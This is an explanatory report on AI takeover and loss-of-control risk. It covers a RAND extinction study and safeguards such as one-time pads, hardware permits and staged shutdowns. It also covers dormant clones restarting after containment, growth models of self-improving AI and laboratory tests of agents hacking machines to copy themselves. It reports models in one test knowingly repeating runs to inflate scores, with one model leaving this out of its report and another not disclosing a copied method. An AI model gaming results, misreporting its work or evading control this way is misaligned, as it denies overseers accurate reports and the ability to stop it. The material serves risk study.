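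They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. People are too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. They also expected the resulting fires to produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

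Diseases were harder to rule out as a cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary carbon dioxide emissions wouldn't cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get people to manufacture them without anyone realising why.

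The team derived four requirements from these cases: the AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep operating without human maintainers. The last requirement concerns the AI's dependence on the physical world. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's judgement that, once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then lose power while some people were still alive.

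This is a good reason to think that an AI would have to be nearly self-sufficient before it could benefit from killing everyone, but an AI can take control without killing everyone. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the campaigning organisation Existential Risk Observatory, makes this point. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. In the discussion below the reply, its author added that an AI in control could take as long as it liked over anything that came next.

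The Dutch example has its own weakness, since the bombs fell during an invasion by a large army, and an AI would need something comparable to make its threats believable. It still shows that an attacker may need to kill very few people to win. The RAND study therefore helps a lot in estimating when an AI would stop needing people alive, but little in estimating when people would lose the ability to stop it, and those dates could be decades apart.

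### Limits that bind any intelligence

In another line of work at RAND, Edward Geist and Alvin Moon looked for limits that an AI could not overcome, however intelligent it was. Vermeer and Heitzenrater proposed building defences on these limits in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They group the limits under computational complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world.

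Passwords are a simple example of a computational limit. There are about 3 × 10⁴² possible passwords of 30 random letters. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need far longer than the age of the universe to try them all. Intelligence helps people solve puzzles by finding patterns, but a random password has none.

In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's example, Alice sends Bob a message, and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan first finds stored keys, so the defenders move the keys offline. As the defenders assume AIvan has more and more abilities, they add shielding against stray radio signals and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they assume AIvan can invent new physics, and they switch to a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message. Alice and Bob share this key in advance and use it only once.

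Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a cleverer mathematician might break it. A one-time pad doesn't rely on such a problem. Suppose AIvan intercepts four scrambled letters. One possible key turns them into STOP, another turns them into WAIT, and every other four-letter message has a key too. Since all the keys are equally likely, AIvan learns only the message's length.

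AIvan could still ignore the message and persuade Bob to read it out. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept this, but argue that persuasion is uncertain and might expose the AI. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each person, and their decisions were independent, it would have only a 0.1% chance of persuading all three people in a group of three. But if it could try 1,000 separate groups, it would have about a 63% chance of succeeding with at least one. The rule works much better if people report failed attempts, so that the AI can't keep trying.

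*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* sees merit in using several people but is unconvinced by many of the other safeguards. Even a computer worm built by people, Stuxnet, crossed an air gap, which is a physical separation between a computer and outside networks. The paper also argues that thorough security reviews could take years, so relying on them assumes a slow takeoff. There is also a great deal to protect, because an AI that wanted to frighten people into submission could look for a weak point among weapons, water supplies, nuclear power plants and self-driving cars.

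Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each defence to use up the attacker's time, compute or energy and to raise the chance of detection. They don't claim that the defences would be perfect. This aim is modest and probably achievable for a particular system, such as the controls of a power station. Protecting a whole society is harder because an AI can look for a place that nobody has protected. We can't infer how many such places there are from proven limits on codebreaking.

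### From impossible to extremely costly

Gruetzemacher builds on the RAND work to offer the most complete framework for using an AI's dependence on the physical world against it. He argues that engineers can turn irreversible losses of control into ones that are extremely costly but reversible. They would list every condition people need to regain control, then use physical and mathematical limits to keep those conditions in place.

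For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic permit from infrastructure that people controlled. The check would be built into their hardware so that new software couldn't remove it. If an AI captured the robots, people could stop them by withholding the permits. After an emergency shutdown of the power grid, two people might also have to confirm in person that the grid could restart.

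These measures would keep an AI dependent on people for longer, though they wouldn't prevent it from going rogue. In the timing test, they increase the time it needs to become unstoppable. They may not do so in every case. Gruetzemacher admits that a complete list of assumptions would require a large and continuing effort, that it isn't clear which organisation could manage this, and that many of the measures would have limited effect unless most of the world adopted them. For example, one manufacturer making robots without permits could undo much of the benefit.

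He then divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI intentionally undermines human control. An accidental loss of control can result from over-dependence, or from many AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise them. He recommends a different kind of response to each.

Accidental cases call for circuit breakers, which act automatically when conditions pass a set limit. Besides trading halts, he cites power grids that disconnect when their frequency becomes abnormal and nuclear reactors that shut down when readings leave the safe range. A circuit breaker separates the interacting systems, and people can reset it once they have found the fault. If the breaker fails, the systems should disconnect.

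Adversarial cases call for staged escalation, because an intelligent opponent adapts to whatever people do. Officials would begin with limited measures and move to more drastic ones, getting approval from a higher level at each step. They would keep every measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The idea of an escalation ladder comes from Cold War nuclear strategy, but here it serves more to keep the response in proportion than to send signals to the opponent.

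Both kinds of response come in three classes, according to how much infrastructure people would have to restrict.

| Class | Staged escalation, for adversarial cases | Circuit breakers, for accidental cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing beyond a single site | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, steps that need human approval |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Shutdowns of networks and compute, with international help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks |
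| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and factories, despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns in several countries at once |

Gruetzemacher is wary of automatic Class 2 shutdowns because a false alarm could cause a catastrophe. Losing power and supply chains could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He also wants governments to prepare supplies of food and medicine, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect people to survive it. An AI that believed leaders would order one might also be less willing to attempt a takeover.

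He classifies adversarial cases by how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A highly capable AI that has just escaped is in what he calls the "self-exfiltration window", when it still relies on computers that people can identify because it hasn't yet built backups. If it becomes deeply embedded, it can prepare for every measure people might take. A less capable AI could also become hard to remove by spreading many copies across cloud services and household devices. The strength of the case for a recovery window therefore depends partly on how quickly an AI can embed itself.

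Staged escalation works poorly when there is little time to act. Suppose officials spend two days learning that isolation has failed, four more trying network restrictions and another four getting approval to cut the power. They can't cut it until the tenth day. If the AI needs a week to embed itself, starting with the weakest measure makes them too late. Gruetzemacher allows for automatic triggers with extreme thresholds in cases where people could no longer carry out containment themselves, but he leaves the details to later work.

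He also proposes that a class of measures should become available when the damage from an incident roughly matches the damage the measures would do. This prevents overreaction, but it may be a poor rule against an AI that does little damage until it is ready. Against such an AI, officials would need to act on expected damage, which is much harder to agree on than damage they can see.

Gruetzemacher also describes how dormant clones could restart after containment. An AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that governments are lifting restrictions, it restarts the AI, which now has information about how its last attempt failed. People could prevent this by replacing the hardware or keeping the restrictions indefinitely, but he doubts they would do either unless the damage had been close to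 existential.

The framework does not cover how people would detect an AI or verify an alarm, and Gruetzemacher lists this gap among its limitations. It is best understood as a plan for using time people already have, with some ideas for getting more.

### Getting people to do the work

An AI that needs human labour could get it without people agreeing to its plans, by paying them, threatening them or deceiving them about whom they were working for. Most people who keep a power station running don't know which computers use the electricity. They would keep supplying a rogue AI's hardware without any persuasion, unless someone identified the hardware and told them to stop.

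The Existential Risk Observatory adds in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI might steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire anyone it needed. It criticises the RAND team for expecting an AI to need capable robots to spread a pathogen, when it could employ people instead. But the RAND team did include persuasion among its four requirements, so the disagreement is about how reliably an AI could get such help in secret.

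Human rulers show why dependence alone gives people little power. A dictator depends on soldiers, farmers and engineers, and would fall within weeks if they all refused to work. But each gains little by refusing alone and may suffer for it, so the dictator can stay in power for decades. An AI could depend on millions of people in the same way. Their labour would give them leverage only if enough of them knew about the AI, wanted to stop it and could act together.

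An AI that depends on people has to keep many of them cooperating, and any of them might discover what they are working for. Cotra and Lee discussed how this risk to the AI would change as it needed fewer workers. Cotra was particularly worried about the point at which an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, because it could then rely on a small group that it had coerced or that had willingly changed sides. Coercing or winning over enough people would be much harder if the AI needed tens of millions.

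Lee thought that an AI might be able to direct a whole society by giving expert instructions to workers wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doubted that a thousand workers would be enough, because mines, forests and telephone lines are spread over the whole world, and he expected the number to be closer to tens of millions. He also hoped that people wouldn't put up with this.

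In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. She uses self-sufficiency as a forecasting milestone and as something to watch for. An AI that attempted a takeover before it was self-sufficient would have to work towards self-sufficiency, and some of the steps, such as acquiring robots or factories, would be hard to hide.

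### How soon robots could replace people

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They agree on much of the evidence, including that companies already produce thousands of humanoid robots that aren't very useful yet, but they disagree about why the robots aren't useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the robots' minds, in which case better AI would solve it. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are a major problem too.

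Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is still difficult for robots. A human body can also work for decades and heal its cuts, while a robot might need repairs after a few days. Lee saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later they still weren't, although as far as he knew they needed no major technological breakthrough. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest of the work, which would leave AI dependent on those people.

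Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how fast robots could multiply once AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. It predicts that this growth will start after AI has sped up its own research, and will be slower than that speedup. In the first stage, AI would direct human workers and might raise physical output about tenfold, by roughly doubling what each worker produces, tripling the efficiency of firms and doubling the number of manual workers. Factories full of robots would then build more robots and factories. Much later, tiny machines might do the same work faster.

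The note uses two methods to estimate how long the robot population would initially take to double. The first starts from American manufacturing, which uses physical capital worth about twice its annual output. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which better management by AI might cut to a year or less. The second compares a robot's cost with its earnings. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. The cost of new factories, and of building them quickly, raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human labour bring it back to about a year.

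Both estimates are far shorter than the six years the world's robot population most recently took to double. The note also predicts that the growth rate will double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, as production gets cheaper. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* suggests an even faster pace, with a machine economy copying all its parts every few months.

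These figures greatly affect how long the dependence would last. If an AI starts with 10,000 robots as capable as people and needs 10 million to replace its human workers, the number of robots must double ten times.

| Assumption | Time to reach 10 million robots |
|---|---|
| The population doubles every six years | 60 years |
| It doubles every year | 10 years |
| It doubles in a year at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings | About 5.4 years |

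Even in the fastest row, people have years, much longer than they would have against an AI that needed only to copy its software. But those years start when robots first become as capable as people, and companies might build most of the 10 million robots themselves before any AI went rogue. Planned Obsolescence predicts that AI companies and chip manufacturers will race to automate their own production as soon as they can. An AI that waited for them to finish would already be running a robot economy and wouldn't need to build one.

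Robots might also be unnecessary. Cotra thinks a very capable AI could skip humanoid robots by having people in laboratories develop tiny, self-replicating biological machines. Lee accepts that smart enough AIs would probably find some such route, but thinks it might take decades to develop. Nobody has good evidence about this, so it is hard to set a firm lower limit on how long the dependence would last.

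### When institutions no longer want to stop

Robots and AI could also remove human leverage without any AI going rogue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to function. That need gives people influence beyond what they exert deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy.

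A government that gets most of its taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. It also needs soldiers who obey orders and officials who turn up for work. If AI did most of the work, the government could get its money from AI companies and its security from machines. A general strike would then stop very little. The paper compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can give less attention to what their citizens want.

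In a competitive economy, a company that kept people in charge might lose to one that let AI decide. This could happen even if neither the owners nor the AI wanted less human control. Wealth would then shape politics and culture in ways that made it easier to hand over more work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could permanently lose influence this way, even if no single step looked catastrophic.

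The off switch might work throughout, but using it would do too much harm, as in the earlier example of an AI that runs payments and hospital logistics. It might also expose the country to its rivals. The argument from physical dependence doesn't help here, because by this stage people would depend on the machines more than the machines depended on them.

Gruetzemacher calls this "slow capture". His usual remedy for accidental losses of control is a circuit breaker, which can be tripped by a sudden event such as a stock market falling 7% in an hour. It is hard to see what would trip one here, because a society's dependence on AI may become excessive without a sudden change on any one day. Slow capture seems to need a regular test instead, such as running a hospital or a payment system without AI for a week each year to check that people still can.

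Events might not go as Kulveit and colleagues fear. People could keep political and economic power without working. For example, pensioners vote, and shareholders control companies whose work they couldn't do themselves. If AI systems did what their users wanted, people could also ask them to warn of lost influence and help preserve it. A process that takes decades gives voters and governments many chances to change course.

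These objections have some merit, particularly the last. A slow process is easier to interrupt than a sudden attack, as long as people notice it and can still act. But property and voting rights are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them, and those institutions would depend less and less on people. Good advice from AI might not help much either if each country or company expected to fall behind by being the only one to follow it. The outcome seems to depend on whether people write protections into law while their labour still gives them bargaining power.

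Lee's view of robots gives another reason for doubt. If people and robots remain complements for decades, as he expects, employers and governments will keep needing human workers, and the slide may be slow or incomplete. On Cotra's timeline, people would have far less time to adapt. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* goes further in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, expecting AI to surpass humans in every area in about five years unless people change course. The co-author thinks complete disempowerment could be more likely than not, whether it comes quickly through a rogue AI or more gradually.

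## How fast AI could improve: growth models and measured trends

Robots and factories take years to build, but AI could also improve through better software on existing chips. If AI did the research behind that software, each improvement might speed up the next, as I. J. Good expected. The pace matters for the timing test because it affects how soon an AI that had escaped control would become unstoppable. Researchers model this feedback loop with two short equations, and measurements from 2026 give some idea of whether it has begun.

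### Software that improves itself

Suppose that the number of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research. Let A be the software level, meaning how much useful work the software gets out of each chip, and let K be all the research effort so far. The model assumes that

A = K^r, and dK/dt is proportional to A.

The exponent r measures how strongly software improves as research accumulates. Doubling K, the total research done so far, would double the software level A if r were 1, quadruple it if r were 2, and raise it by about 41% if r were 0.5. Because the software does the research, K grows faster as the software improves, at a rate proportional to A.

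Each doubling of A requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because the easy discoveries come first. But the AI also works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates if r is higher and slows down if it is lower.

A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about 4.2 months, the third takes 3 months and the tenth takes eight days. All ten take about 20 months. If research became six times as fast as soon as AI took it over, the first doubling would take one month, and each later doubling would also take a sixth as long.

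| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold gain if the first doubling takes 6 months | Thousandfold gain if it takes 1 month | Tenth doubling if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 148 months | 25 months | 4.8 months |
| 1 | the same | 60 months | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 38 months | 6.3 months | 11 days |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months | 3.3 months | 1.3 days |

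The recovery window opens only when an AI escapes control, which could happen late in the process. In the fastest case, an AI that escaped at the start would take more than three months to reach the thousandfold gain, while people might need only days or weeks to respond to an emergency. If it escaped after the sixth doubling, the remaining four would take about ten days. People who needed ten days to respond, as in the earlier example, would then face software 16 times as good as when they started.

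If r stayed above 1, the growth model would predict infinitely good software after a finite time, which is impossible, so r has to fall at some point. Training a large AI model also takes weeks or months, so doublings that took a day or two would have to come from changes that needed little retraining. The variable A measures efficiency rather than danger. After a thousandfold gain, one chip could do the work of a thousand, but nobody knows how many doublings it would take to make a rogue AI unstoppable.

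The value of r is also very uncertain. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of about 1.2. In the simple model, if the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold gain takes 15 months at the top of this range and about 9,000 years at the bottom, though people would build more chips long before then. The median is close enough to 1 that if it is modestly too high, progress could slow down rather than accelerate.

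Overall, Davidson and Houlden guessed there was a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. This would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's classification.

### Running out of experiments

The equations count only thinking as research, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models. That takes compute, and the equations assume a fixed supply of chips. Suppose that thinking and experiments matter equally, so that making the thinking four times as fast makes research only twice as fast. The speed of research then rises with the square root of A, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if r is above 2. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold gain would take more than 17 years instead of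 about three.

This calculation could be too pessimistic. Better software can reduce the compute that experiments need as well as speed up thinking, and if the estimate of r already accounts for scarce compute, subtracting it again counts it twice. The calculation could also be too optimistic, because in some kinds of work no amount of one input makes up for a shortage of another, as when a bakery with one oven hires a hundred bakers.

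Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labour could replace compute. It reports that labour could easily do so in one version of the analysis but not in the other, which took account of how large the leading models had become, so the data were compatible with both sides of the dispute.

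More direct evidence came in November 2026 from METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff interviewed employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

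METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the full findings, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software. If each normally contributes half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If labour and experiments matter equally in improving software, labour then has to become nine times as productive, since 3 is the square root of 9. Cotra put the required labour speedup at four to nine times, then raised it to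 about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

Davidson (2026) concluded in *Updates from METR report* that the strictest view of the compute bottleneck must be wrong, because progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled when labour accelerated but compute did not. Davidson still thought that a shortage of compute could slow research later, and that people might discover some algorithms only by training at larger scales. Davidson wrote that an intelligence explosion "could go either way", but expected full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without one.

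That seems a fair reading of the evidence. A pace that has doubled once may not double again, and in the simple model a steady pace, however fast, means r is 1. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers another reading, that Anthropic's public models made a single jump and then went on improving at the old rate, but he argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out. Those models do make a single jump less likely, but a year of data with such a wide confidence interval can't show whether the acceleration is compounding. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could arrive within a year depends on compounding acceleration.

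### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, gives a month-by-month timeline for this kind of growth at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its newest model, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. By March, the company has an AI workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up thirtyfold, but bottlenecks mean that research goes only about four times as fast. By September, a more advanced model is making a year's worth of progress every week, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

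The takeoff in this scenario lasts most of a year, which is slow compared with Bostrom's hours or days. But if OpenBrain took two weeks to investigate an alarm in September, its AI research would advance by about two years. The evidence investigators gathered at the start might by then describe an outdated system.

The forecast dates have changed several times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, which would move the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all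 its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts little in August, but a great deal after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without help from AI, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

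The authors found progress behind schedule in February and ahead of it in November, but they compared benchmark scores the first time and the speed of research the second, so the findings don't quite conflict. The change still shows how unsettled these forecasts are. Less than three months before the November update, the chance of a speedup this large by that month was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. They wrote the update quickly, warned that it might contain errors, and named METR's study as their biggest single reason for changing their minds. Their new dates therefore depend heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

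Their simpler methods also disagree by about a year. Extrapolating the AI's judgement about which experiments to run gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while extrapolating how much Anthropic's employees say AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the main model that matched METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR has a more direct measure of what AI can do, called the time horizon. It asks skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

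Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had estimated about seven months when it introduced the measure in March 2025. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, in about 22 months, after just over six more doublings.

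METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these hours measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, so a rogue agent might need much less than 27 hours to do damage that would take a person 27 hours. On the other hand, the people in METR's tests were new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would often have been quicker. The tasks are also more clearly defined than most real work, since a program can check whether the agent has succeeded.

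The trend itself is fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The meaning of a doubling is less clear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a steady doubling time could hide changes in the real rate of progress.

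Progress may also be slower outside the kind of work METR mostly tests. Developers improve AI partly through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, but all three were weighted towards programming and mathematics. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its employees found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

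Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that there is a very large gap between the task lengths extrapolated from METR's results and those AI handles in real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on the tasks that AI completes for their staff. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress. A constant gap would only delay a takeoff, but Naam says the gap has been growing. If so, there is reason to doubt the extrapolated date altogether, not just to push it back.

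### Can AI do the research alone?

The growth model assumes that AI does all the research, which is much more demanding than helping people do it. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast, however good the AI became at its share. An explosion can't get far until AI can do nearly all of the research, including deciding what to try.

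Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers chose a recent human invention, a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the invention, to find a new training method that beat an existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access. It had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

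Neither model came close to the human result. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied the useful parts of its method from earlier work. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one run scored better by luck, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate their scores. Sol left the repeats out of its report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

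Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the original paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Knowing the method wasn't enough, which suggests that AI still has difficulty carrying out research ideas as well as thinking of them.

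This is the best evidence here that an explosion is not already under way, but it covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. It is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, since AI can make researchers much faster while still depending on them to choose good ideas and catch false claims. As long as AI depends on them in this way, a company's human researchers can slow its progress by stopping work. They would lose this power if AI learned to do their part, and the forecasts for a superhuman researcher are essentially forecasts of when that will happen.

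### Slow institutions

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that better AI changes little until people use it, and that organisations can take years to change how they work. They accept that AI is transformative, that its capabilities will probably keep improving quickly, and that it may come to automate AI research. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits METR's results.

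This argument is convincing for a hospital or a bank. Someone has to buy the system, connect it to old records, train the staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. These delays reduce the danger of dependence, because people can still manage without an AI they haven't yet adopted.

The argument works less well for a rogue AI. An agent that broke into a company's servers wouldn't have to wait for the company to approve a purchase, and its access would depend more on weak security than on organisational change. AI companies also adopt their own models quickly, so research could accelerate inside them while most of the economy changed slowly. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that governments reform institutions and make society more resilient. These reforms would also help with a rogue AI if they came in time, since organisations that are slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to shut it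 down.

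## Laboratory tests of whether AI can copy itself or resist shutdown

A rogue AI could become harder to stop without becoming more intelligent, by copying itself to machines its developer doesn't control or by resisting shutdown. Researchers have tested models for both. They test whether a model can copy itself by telling it to do so and seeing how far it gets. To find out whether a model tends to resist shutdown, they give it some other task, arrange for a shutdown to interrupt the task, and see what the model does.

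A model that can copy itself but never tries to is dangerous mainly because a person could order it to. If a model tries to copy itself and fails, people get a warning.

### The steps a rogue AI would have to complete

In 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR described a threat they called rogue replication, in which an AI obtains its own weights, earns money, rents or takes compute, and survives people's efforts to remove it. The AI would need money to rent computers, but not to break into other people's. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents could soon be able to pay for their own operation. People have already begun trying out agents for trading and freelance work.

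A model that is fairly good at every step may still fail overall. If it had an 80% chance of completing each of the four steps, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only about 41% of the time.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, tested the steps of self-replication separately. Its four groups of tasks were obtaining resources, copying weights out of the developer's systems, running them on new hardware, and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. But a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because a model with only a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about 52% of the time. It is realistic for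 a rogue AI only if nobody notices the failed attempts. Bengio and colleagues say the models tested on RepliBench did well at obtaining compute but less consistently at the other tasks.

These scores are now out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked a simplified form of self-replication, and Air and colleagues cite a rise in AISI's measured success rate from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that a loss of control would require AI to combine its abilities more reliably than current systems could. Three months later, Air and colleagues published a test that combined several of these abilities.

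### From one machine to the next

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told agents to break into a second computer and set up a working AI model there. An attempt counted as successful if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Weights it copied | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | another model's | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | another model's | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | another model's | 81% |
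| GPT-5 | another model's | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | another model's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | another model's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33% |

The rise was very fast, since Anthropic released the three Claude models within about nine months. However, the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and instead copied those of Qwen, a family of open-weight models. To copy itself, a rogue Claude would first have to get its weights out of Anthropic. The percentages also exclude attempts that the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 attempts, and if these count as failures, its success rate falls to about 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense when testing ability, but a forecast of what the model would do should count them.

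Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the second computer in every attempt it didn't refuse, but it usually failed to get the copied model running. Most of the later improvement was in that last stage, which is closer to ordinary software engineering than to hacking. Better programming skills in general may therefore be enough to make models better at copying themselves.

In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy broke into the next machine without human help, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and compare this with the ten days companies typically take to detect an intrusion. If every copy made another each hour and never failed, there would be more than 1,000 copies after ten hours.

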